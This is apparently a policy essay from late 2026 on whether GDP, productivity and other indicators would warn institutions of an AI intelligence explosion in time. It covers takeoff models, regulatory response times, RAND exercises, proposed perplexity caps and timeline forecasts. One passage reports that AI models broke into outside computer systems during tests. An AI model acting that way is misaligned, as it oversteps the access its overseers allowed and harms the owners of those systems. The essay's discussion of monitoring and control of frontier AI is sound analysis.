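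Ordinary corrections to GDP data can be larger than the entire effect of doubling AI research. On October 29, 2026, *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), put US growth for July through September at an annual rate of 3.4%. Less than a month later the government raised the figure to 4.3%, according to Political Wire's *U.S. Economy Grew at Rapid 4.3% Pace in Third Quarter* (2026). A difference of 0.9 points in the annual rate is about 0.22% of a quarter's output, or about $65 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy.

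Growth also varies widely from quarter to quarter for reasons other than AI research. A chart in Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, shows growth rates of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth.

Counting the extra research at full value overstates how much of it would show up in the statistics. National accounts generally record the research a company does for itself at what the company spent on it. If the same staff and chips make twice as many discoveries, spending stays the same, so measured output does not rise until the discoveries lead to something customers buy.

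The effect could grow. If r is 1.5, the same AI labor would be about 23 times as productive after three doublings of effort. Valued at the old price, it would raise GDP by about 3.6% after a little over two years, which economists would notice. But research would surely become cheaper as it became abundant, which would shrink the measured gain. Even if economists did notice it, the feedback loop would already have been running for two years.

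Publishing the statistics also takes time. Suppose research accelerated on July 1 and raised output at once. The first estimate for that quarter would come out almost four months later, and it would be only the first of three (Wiseman 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). Because one unusual quarter is weak evidence, economists would probably want to see a second, in about late January, and perhaps a third, in late April. By then almost ten months would have passed since the acceleration, and Cotra's extrapolation, which she calls naive, reaches superintelligence within a year.

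### The case that growth comes first

Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that the economy would change dramatically before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. He reasons that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the best version, so somebody will build it earlier. In his view, an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would already transform the world, with growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great.

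Christiano turned the idea into a testable prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He calls this a slow takeoff, but doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. AI Impacts, a research group, checked whether past growth followed the same pattern. In one set of estimates, it found two cases where the world economy doubled in some number of years without first completing a doubling over four times as many years. Both were around the agricultural revolution, a period for which figures are very uncertain.

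How much warning a slow takeoff gives depends on how quickly AI's share of the economy grows. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that if AI starts as a tiny part of the economy and grows much faster than the rest, it barely affects total output until shortly before it dominates. A commenter, apparently Christiano, replied with a model in which total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from 100% to 300% of human output. The table compares this with tenfold annual growth in AI output, holding human output constant.

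| Year | Growth if AI output triples each year | Growth if AI output rises tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| Four years before the doubling | 2.4% | 0.01% |
| Three years before | 7% | 0.1% |
| Two years before | 20% | 1.1% |
| One year before | 50% | 11% |
| First year in which output doubles | 100% | 100% |

If AI output triples each year, the economy almost doubles over the four years before its first one-year doubling, and ordinary human growth makes up the rest. Christiano's prediction then holds, and officials get an unmistakable signal two or three years ahead. If AI output grows tenfold each year, the economy grows by only about 12% over those four years, nearly all of it in the last one.

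The commenter raised his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff, meaning no four-year doubling beforehand, from 30% to between 40% and 50%, although he thought that most such worlds would only narrowly miss a four-year doubling. One consideration against a fast takeoff is that people and AI may produce more together than they would separately, which would bring some of the growth forward. He also thought a slow takeoff very likely if general AI systems earned tens of trillions of dollars before AI transformed the economy, but that it could go either way if they earned only tens or hundreds of billions.

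Christiano also expects developers to turn AI into products much faster than earlier industries could develop theirs. This is the best answer to the worry that research will outrun deployment. If adoption took six months instead of two and a half years, the software in use across the economy would be at most one round behind the laboratory's, at least at first.

But even a four-year doubling of world output could come too late to serve as a warning. In Kokotajlo's scenario of an AI that costs $10,000 an hour, output doubles in four years before it doubles in one. The AI is at first too expensive to transform the economy, and by the time it transforms it, the point of no return has passed.

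### Slow adoption and the time it would leave

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason for calm in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish four stages, each with its own limits on how fast it can go: the invention of new methods, the development of products, firms' decisions to adopt those products, and wider diffusion, which may require new laws and new kinds of organization.

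Much of their evidence comes from areas where mistakes can cause serious harm. They reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A more complex system, a tool from the company Epic that predicted sepsis, did well in the company's own tests, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases.

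Even where errors matter less, people can have access to AI without relying on it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours involved using it. Electric power did not show up in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station opened. Factories gained little from it until their owners redesigned them around production lines and changed how people worked.

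Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds no matter how fast AI methods improve, because the benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. If they are right, even a sudden advance in a laboratory would leave institutions years to adapt.

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on adoption is strong, but slow adoption makes economic growth a worse warning sign. Power stations and motors kept improving during the decades when electricity had little effect on productivity, so flat productivity figures didn't reflect how far the technology had come. In Kokotajlo's terms, Narayanan and Kapoor have shown that the delay between capability and growth may be very long. Whether institutions have time to respond during that delay depends on whether AI can do serious damage, or shift power decisively, before most businesses use it.

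Superintelligence may arrive before economic statistics show it, because an AI company can use a new model for its own research without waiting for a hospital to approve it or a factory to move its machines. A government could likewise deploy one system in one ministry. But much practical knowledge exists only inside organizations, and learning from the real world takes time. Developers of self-driving cars needed more than two decades because they could not safely let the cars learn by crashing. An AI that was very good at improving AI might still be poor at running an army. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent, so better statistics would not settle their disagreement with Kokotajlo.

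### What the figures show in late 2026

The AI boom is already visible in GDP, but mainly as spending on construction and equipment. Business investment outside housing grew at an annual rate of 12.7% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Wiseman. Spending on information processing equipment rose 37.4%, compared with 9.6% for software and 7.5% for research and development. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, adds that data centers displaced home building, which fell 3.3%, and that imports of computer chips reduced the gain in GDP. An imported chip is added to GDP as investment and subtracted as an import, so the two cancel out.

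A data center therefore adds to GDP as soon as a company builds it, even if its computers never do anything useful. If the company then doubles its research speed by writing better software for the same computers, GDP does not change. Growth of 4.3% is good evidence that companies and consumers are spending heavily, but it is almost no help in judging how fast AI is improving.

Productivity should be a better guide, because it measures how much the economy produces for each hour worked. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the past two years. Labor's share of income has changed more. International Business Times reported in December 2026 that pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the same quarter,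 and 2026 is on course to be the first year below 50% since records began in 1929. Automation would push the share down, but so would anything else that raises profits faster than pay.

In software, some of the gains disappear between writing code and getting it to users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise to match. Some of the extra code may be worthless, and some may still need review or customers who want it. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this pattern. An AI company loses less of the gain, since it can use a better training method without selling anything, but it still loses some. At Anthropic, the amount of code rose far more than the pace of model improvement.

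Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows twelve indicators meant to detect an AI-driven economic transformation. It reported "no decisive evidence of transformation" as of July 1, 2026. Six indicators, including growth in output and in labor productivity, were neutral. Real interest rates, electricity generation and two measures of investment in information technology gave mild evidence of transformation. Capital's share of income gave strong evidence, as did the share of business assets made up of software and research.

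For each indicator, the lab simulates what might have happened if the indicator had stayed near its 2010 level, with its usual fluctuations. It calls the evidence strong if the real figure is at or above the 95th percentile of these simulations. Capital's share was already rising before today's AI existed, and a continuation of that trend is enough to count as strong evidence. The lab also averages each indicator over a year, which smooths out noise but delays the detection of any sudden change.

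### Indicators that could move earlier

In *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future*, Korinek (2023) advises policymakers to monitor AI's performance on work tasks, investment in research and chips, and adoption by businesses, as well as productivity and jobs. He models business as usual and two scenarios in which AI learns to do all human work, one in 20 years and the other in five. Wages rise at first in all three scenarios, and in the two AI scenarios they collapse only as machines approach the ability to do all human work. A government that took rising wages as reassurance could therefore be wrong until quite late in the transition.

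Other indicators could move sooner than GDP, but each has its own blind spot.

| Indicator | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of AI research | Whether AI is accelerating its own development | Whether the acceleration will continue |
| Unreleased models | What the leading developer can do now | How useful the models will be outside tests |
| Spending on chips and data centers | How much computing power companies will soon have | What they use it for, or how efficient their software is |
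| AI company revenue | How much customers value the models on sale | The value of models kept for internal use |
| Long-term real interest rates | Whether investors expect much faster growth | Anything investors don't know, or why rates rose |

Real interest rates, which exclude inflation, could rise years before growth does. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them more. A higher return on machines also pushes rates up. But government deficits and companies borrowing to build data centers can also raise rates, even if the AI in those data centers later disappoints. The mild rise that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found is consistent with any of these.

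Kokotajlo considers the market value of leading AI companies a significantly better gauge than GWP, because share prices reflect the profits investors expect. But investors can only act on what they know, so a company with a secret breakthrough might look no more valuable than its rivals.

Companies can measure revenue exactly, and it is a meaningful measure in Christiano's model. If revenue kept tripling until it was a large part of the world economy, officials would have some years of warning. But revenue could also mislead them badly, because a company that moved its chips from serving customers to doing research might report lower revenue just as its research sped up. Spending on chips would not reveal this, because an intelligence explosion driven by software could run on machines the company already owned.

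Unreleased models are a more direct sign of what is coming. METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic rose when METR included them. But Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, cautions that testing a model does not show whether products based on it are useful. A model can test very well and still be too unreliable for most jobs.

The speed of AI research is the best early indicator of an intelligence explosion because it directly reflects the feedback loop. METR could detect a doubling in that speed that would hardly show up in GDP, even if the cause were uncertain. However, METR could measure Anthropic's progress only with the company's permission.

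## How long institutions take to respond

METR published its findings about Anthropic on November 5, 2026, roughly 13 months after the faster progress it described began. Some of that delay was unavoidable, because a change of pace shows up only after several new models. Once officials notice a development, they still have to agree that it matters, decide what to do, put the decision into force and enforce it.

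| Stage | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | From the start of faster progress at Anthropic to METR's public report | About 13 months |
| Agreeing that it matters | From Anthropic revealing a model's hacking ability to a White House order ready for signature | Under two months |
| Deciding | From the proposal of the EU's AI Act to a political agreement on it | 32 months |
| Putting into force | From that agreement to the Act's first bans | 14 months |
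| Enforcing | From the Act's duties for general-purpose AI to the power to punish violations | 12 months |

These times come from different cases, so their sum isn't a typical total. A government can also skip stages if it already has the powers it needs.

### Laws that take years

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The act covers uses of AI from hiring software to medical devices, and its duties take effect on different dates.

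| Date | Step | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Political agreement | 32 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring | 45 |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 51 |
| August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties | 63 |
| August 2026, or December 2027 under a proposed delay | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring | 63 or 79 |
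| August 2027, or August 2028 under a proposed delay | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products | 75 or 87 |

The Commission proposed the delays in November 2025, partly because the technical standards that companies would need to follow were not ready.

The EU's original proposal for the AI Act had no separate rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later, and lawmakers added such rules during the negotiations. The rules began to apply 32 months after ChatGPT's release, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them after 44 months. These intervals are a fair measure of how long the EU needs to respond to a surprise when it is already discussing a relevant bill.

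Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can now fine a developer and restrict or recall a model from the European market. These powers meet part of the standard for an adequate response, but the Act mostly applies to models that companies offer in Europe. It may not cover a developer in California that uses an unreleased model to speed up its own research.

American states have moved faster, with more modest laws. In February 2024 a California senator introduced SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. The governor vetoed it that September. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report serious incidents, but does not include the shutdown requirement. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, about twelve months after it was introduced and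 23 months after SB 1047 was introduced.

New York's RAISE Act will have taken about 22 months to reach its effective date of January 1, 2027. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that the act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million, less than 0.2% of any covered developer's annual revenue. Illinois's SB 315 goes further. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it in July 2026 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The governor signed it that month, but the audits don't start until 2028.

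Congress could also override state laws before they have much effect. In June 2026 the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft bill that would temporarily block some of them.

Of these laws, only SB 53 took effect within about a year of being introduced, which is all the time institutions would have under Cotra's extrapolation. SB 53 gives California more information about frontier AI but no power to stop its development.

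### June 2026

The US government acted much faster in 2026. According to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, Anthropic revealed in April that its Claude Mythos Preview model was extraordinarily good at finding flaws that hackers could exploit. By May 21, President Trump had an executive order ready to sign. He rejected it hours before the signing, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, and signed a scaled-back version on June 2, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

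The executive order gave three federal agencies 60 days to set up classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities and decide which models were capable enough to cover. They also had to design a voluntary framework for working with developers, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) explains that the framework might give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release. The order expressly ruled out any licensing requirement.

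Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models (Lawfare, October 2026). The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called this a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. The ban on foreigners may have removed the models for everyone because a company that sells to the public online can't easily check every user's nationality. Both models returned on July 1, after 19 days.

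On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a few government-vetted organizations. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's objection that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

These events show that governments can respond to AI quickly. The Commerce Department needed no new law because export controls already existed. Little more than two months passed between the revelation about Mythos Preview and the withdrawal of its successors.

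The evidence about the administration's competence is less encouraging. It had no published standard that a company could meet or an outsider could check. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) attributes the withdrawal to security fears, whereas Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the government was mainly punishing Anthropic, which it was already fighting over military uses of Claude. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but not in this way. The voluntary framework did little to clarify matters. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, officials reportedly finished it in early August and declined to publish it. The Information reported in November that they were still refusing to release information about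 it.

The legal basis was also weak. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully create mandatory licensing without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. Export controls let officials avoid this problem, but they are poorly suited to judging whether a model is safe for Americans to use. An informal system can work for a while if companies prefer to cooperate. It is most likely to fail when a company believes it is close to superintelligence and has the most to gain from going to court.

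A larger gap is that both interventions restricted who could use a finished model, but neither is known to have stopped Anthropic or OpenAI from training the next one or using existing models for AI research. The government showed that it could control releases within days, which would help against hackers, but an intelligence explosion could happen inside a company without any model being released.

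### What officials might do in a crisis

RAND, a research organization that often advises the US government, has used role-playing exercises to explore how officials might handle such a situation. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants played senior officials whose staffs gave them options. A simulated National Security Advisor led the discussion, and the group had to recommend a course of action to the president.

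The exercise began with intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had approved a $200 billion program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, a lower bar than superintelligence. Later, a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for direct government support.

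Participants often recommended investing more and relaxing energy regulations so that American companies could move faster. Some also wanted to give AI companies access to sensitive or classified data. Those most worried about falling behind China favored speeding up American AI or countering China's progress, while those most worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

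The groups lacked information that would have helped them choose. They could not easily tell whether China's timetable was realistic or whether the American company really had AGI. They also wanted a quick way to assess whether reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage. How much time they thought they had depended on what they took AGI to mean. Participants who expected a first-mover advantage wanted an aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its normal procedures.

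An exercise like this can't measure how long a real government would take to respond. If anything, it makes responding look easier than it would be, because the participants learned of both developments from their briefings rather than having to discover them. Even so, they struggled to agree on what the developments meant. A real administration would have the same trouble interpreting a company's private test results, and its main source of evidence would be the company asking for help.

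The exercises also show that a fast response need not slow AI down. An administration could meet every deadline and use the time it saved to help its favored company go faster. In judging whether institutions respond in time, that would still count as an inadequate response unless the help came with government powers to stop or steer the company's work.

### Preparing options in advance

In 2026 RAND proposed a way to deal with this uncertainty, which Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarizes as keeping America's options open. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.) RAND calls it a "Freedom of Action" strategy. It has four parts:

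- investing in AI safety and in tools that keep people in control
- learning to monitor leading AI systems and the computing power behind them, at home and abroad, and to verify international agreements
- reforming national security agencies so that they can use AI and respond to it
- preparing citizens, companies and government for disruption, including "break-glass plans" for crises

A break-glass plan, which sets out emergency measures in advance, could shorten several stages of a response. For example, Congress could pass a law letting a regulator inspect a company's data centers and order a temporary halt if independent evaluators found that AI research had reached a specified speed. Before that happened, lawyers could draft the order, the regulator could hire inspectors, and everyone involved could practice. If evaluators then reported that speed, officials would still have to check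 the evidence, but they would not need to pass a law or build an agency first.

RAND compares seven broad strategies for the United States without assuming that it should halt AI development. They include American dominance, joint development with China, a verified global moratorium, and accelerating AI development while trusting competition to make it safer. The bleakest is to prepare protected settlements in case every attempt at prevention fails. The best choice depends on how close dangerous AI is, whether people and AI can coexist, whether rivals can restrain themselves or one another, and whether anyone can gain a decisive strategic advantage. RAND thinks a unilateral strategy might make sense if a single country could gain that advantage, but not if AI spread too widely for anyone to dominate.

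Some preparations are useful under nearly all of these assumptions. Better monitoring would help a government decide whether to race, negotiate or halt. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, has called for mandatory incident reports and the power to investigate them, more visibility into how companies use AI internally, and response powers ready "before the next major incident".

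But a government can lose options by waiting. Verifying a moratorium may take years of technical work and negotiation, so by the time a government learns that it needs one, it may be too late to arrange. Some options also conflict with each other. For example, helping a domestic company race ahead could make China less willing to agree to joint limits. Clark thinks the United States is in practice mostly following the acceleration strategy, which he compares to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

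### A century of change in a decade

The philosophers MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that even good institutions would struggle with the pace they expect. They start with the growth of research effort. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that AI's total research effort grows at least 25-fold a year, because each year companies have about 2.5 times more computing power for running models than the year before and use it about ten times as efficiently.

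AI contributes little to total research effort while it is far less capable than people. Once it matches them, it accounts for most of the growth in that effort. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold each year after that point, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. They calculate that making a century of technological progress in ten years would require at least a 600-fold increase in research effort. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and limited equipment, and the increase in the conservative scenario is still about a thousand times larger.

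That margin is less secure than it looks. If a drug trial has to last two years, a million more AI researchers can design a better trial but can't make the patients age faster. But MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress doesn't depend on the slowest field, and that simulations and better use of existing data could replace many experiments. They think AI will likely match human researchers within two decades, and possibly within a few years.

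To show what much faster change might mean for politics, one thought experiment compresses the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that he and the others would probably have chosen a much riskier course if they'd had to decide within 24 hours.

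Faster technological change could be worse than a fast-forwarded history, because people would not speed up along with technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to everyone being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day while technology advances at its usual rate. At that ratio, the 39 months between the AI Act's proposal and its entry into force would contain more than 30 years of technological change.

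MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that governments could leave some problems for superintelligent advisers to solve, but not those that arrive before superintelligence does. Other problems can be solved only in advance. For example, countries that don't yet know who will lead in AI might each agree to share power, as insurance against losing. Once one of them is clearly ahead, it has much less reason to sign. The same is true of agreements on who may use resources in space, because a country that could already claim them all would be giving something up.

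This is a strong argument for preparing early, even for someone who doubts that a century of progress would fit into a decade. If technology advanced only three times as fast as usual, 39 months would bring almost ten years of change.

### When governments move in weeks

Governments have responded to some emergencies much faster than they pass ordinary laws. On September 11, 2001, American officials ordered every civilian aircraft to land about an hour after the first plane hit the World Trade Center. In 2008 Congress approved a $700 billion rescue of the financial system 18 days after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, even though the House of Representatives rejected the first version. In March 2020 Congress passed economic relief worth about $2 trillion within 16 days of the World Health Organization calling COVID-19 a pandemic.

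Grounding the planes is the most useful comparison because it stopped an activity that was under way. Officials already had the legal authority, and air traffic controllers could speak to every pilot. Nobody has similar control over frontier AI training. A government could probably establish that control, because the chips are in a limited number of large data centers, but it would need to know which data centers mattered and have people who could check what they were running.

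COVID-19 shows how long the early stages of a response can take. Congress's relief came 87 days after the first public warning, China's report of a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases at the end of December 2019. Many governments spent most of that time deciding whether the threat was serious enough to justify unpopular measures. Once they decided it was, they restricted work and travel within days, often under public health powers they already had.

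An AI emergency might not be as obvious. Everyone could see the planes and the falling share prices, but a company's models can become much better at research without causing any visible damage. If the first unmistakable event came after the point of no return, even a response within an hour would be too late.

An event that frightens officials may not lead to strong action. In late July 2026, AI companies began disclosing that their models had broken into outside computer systems during tests. On September 29, two months after Anthropic's first disclosure, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a one-page document under which companies largely police themselves. The accord calls for four layers of checks, including outside reviews and supervision by an independent board.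 Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called it only "a start". The accord leaves room for future laws, but it isn't an adequate response because it has no means of enforcement.

AI could also make government faster by drafting rules, summarizing thousands of public comments and predicting how a policy would work. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine AI diplomats finding agreements that human negotiators would miss, and they recommend removing rules that prevent officials from using advanced AI. Trump launched an AI-powered website for federal services on the day of the accord, but helping citizens find forms is a very different task from advising a president on decisions.

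How much AI could speed up an institution's response depends on which stages take the most time. Suppose a regulation takes 30 months, with 12 spent on drafting and analysis and 18 on consultation, negotiation and waiting for votes. If AI reduced drafting and analysis to zero, the regulation would still take 18 months. To move faster than that, officials would have to shorten the consultation or give someone authority to act sooner, and either change could remove a useful check. AI would probably help more with noticing problems, since a model could analyze a company's internal data in hours if the government had access to that data.

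### Companies that propose to slow themselves down

AI companies already have that data and could change their plans without waiting for a legislature. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that the companies agree on limits based on how well their models predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's measurements as a first step, even though they would help competitors judge OpenAI's progress.

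The measure is perplexity. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. The loss is the average surprise at the token that actually comes next:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(actual next token)

Here N is the number of tokens, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If a model gives the correct token a probability of one half every time, its loss is about 0.69 and its perplexity is 2. A better model gives the correct tokens higher probabilities, so both numbers fall.

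Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity, another name for this loss, reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not know what those capabilities will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's proposal that developers commit to stopping at a shared limit until they can understand and monitor AI well enough to continue. One possible milestone for resuming is a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning that a model writes down.

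OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman adopted the broader idea on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*, which argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. In a commentary of the same title, Downes (2026) dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This criticism is fair to the proposal as it stands, because Altman and Brockman have not bound any company to stop, but it is too harsh on the idea, since a fixed threshold with a safety condition would be a real limit.

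*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes two obvious weaknesses of perplexity. It measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and misses the later training that teaches the model to reason and do tasks. OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and was far more capable. Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which makes each token easier to predict and lowers Anthropic's score. Companies could fix this by measuring loss per character on the same text, but differences in training data would remain.

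A cap on perplexity would slow AI progress but not stop it. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as among the best such models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has already doubled in speed, so halving it would return the company to about its earlier pace. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to those companies, especially if a cap led them to focus entirely on later stages of training.

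Anthropic replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which it published its loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", where recursive self-improvement means AI that keeps improving itself. He accepted that loss is an excellent research tool but argued that it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that comes after pretraining.

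Twelve days passed between Pachocki's article and Kaplan's reply. By then OpenAI and Anthropic, though fierce competitors, had published sensitive data and agreed that they needed some way to pace their work. That is very quick compared with legislation, but they had not agreed on a measure, a limit or a penalty for exceeding it. A pact between them would also leave out Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers, any of which could keep going while the two companies waited.

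Anthropic has separately proposed three measures that bear more directly on an intelligence explosion: how much AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also promises to embed evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluators would still need permission to publish their findings, and someone outside the company would need the power to act on them.

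## How likely it is that superintelligence comes first

A response that takes five years would be too late if superintelligence is three years away, but not if it is thirty years away. In November 2026, several forecasters moved their predicted dates much earlier, largely because METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Others still expect superintelligence to take decades.

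### The forecasts

On November 10, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, published new forecasts for two milestones (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The first is a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which exists once a company would rather rely only on automated AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The second is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and could automate all white-collar work. All of the authors think an SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028.

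Six days later, Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board, said in an interview that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year (Patel, 2026). He meant AI so much better than people at almost everything that people would have very little chance of controlling it.

His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, had just shortened his own forecast. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) also thinks forecasters are right to shorten their timelines, but worries that some now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default.

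In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed about the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029.

The latest dates come from a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the survey, which asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting world events) about a milestone the institute calls AGI.

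| Forecaster | Date (2026) | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 10 | SAR in 2027 | Likely | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 10 | TED-AI before 2028 | 35–65% | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Patel | November 13 | AI as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 | Expected, with no percentage | None stated |
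| Christiano | November 16 | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government, within a year | About 1 in 3 | Developers do not slow down |
| Mowshowitz | November 18 | SAR in 2027 | Under 50%, but not far under | No collective action to slow down |
| Kokotajlo | November 27 | AI better than any human expert before 2029 | Over 50% | Companies do not slow down substantially |
| Erdil | November 27 | AI better than any human expert before 2029 | About 20% | None stated |
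| Erdil | November 27 | Full automation | Median of 2040 | None stated |
| Panel of AI experts | April–May | Affordable commercial AGI | Median of 2050 | It arrives before 2100 |
| Panel of superforecasters | April–May | Affordable commercial AGI | Median of 2047 | It arrives before 2100 |

### Different milestones and real disagreement

Forecasts differ partly because they refer to different milestones. An SAR only has to be good at AI research, so it should arrive before AI that beats experts at everything. Mowshowitz lists six things people may mean by "timelines", including AI with particular abilities, the point of no return and a visible AI takeover. His own odds vary widely among them. He puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 at not far below 50%, but thinks the point of no return is unlikely to come that year.

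Christiano and the AI Futures Project mostly agree. Christiano's period ends in mid-November 2027, about six weeks before the group's, and he is forecasting AI that is much better than people, whereas TED-AI only has to be better than top experts. His one-in-three estimate is therefore at least as bold as the bottom of the group's range. If he is right about the coming year, superintelligence will almost certainly arrive before the economic transformation that in 2018 he expected to come first.

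The Forecasting Research Institute's milestone requires an AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks. The AI must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor. It must also be on sale, so a company's unreleased model wouldn't count. The panel forecast when more than half of its members would agree that such a system exists.

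These requirements could explain a few years of the gap, but hardly twenty. The standard of ability is lower than TED-AI's, since a 90th-percentile lawyer is much less able than the best lawyer in the world. Most of the gap must therefore come from real disagreement or from asking the panel six months earlier.

The panel is even more cautious than its medians suggest. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the milestone would arrive before 2100 at all, and 2050 is the median date if it does. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, and the overall chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because the medians of two separate answers need not belong to the same person.)

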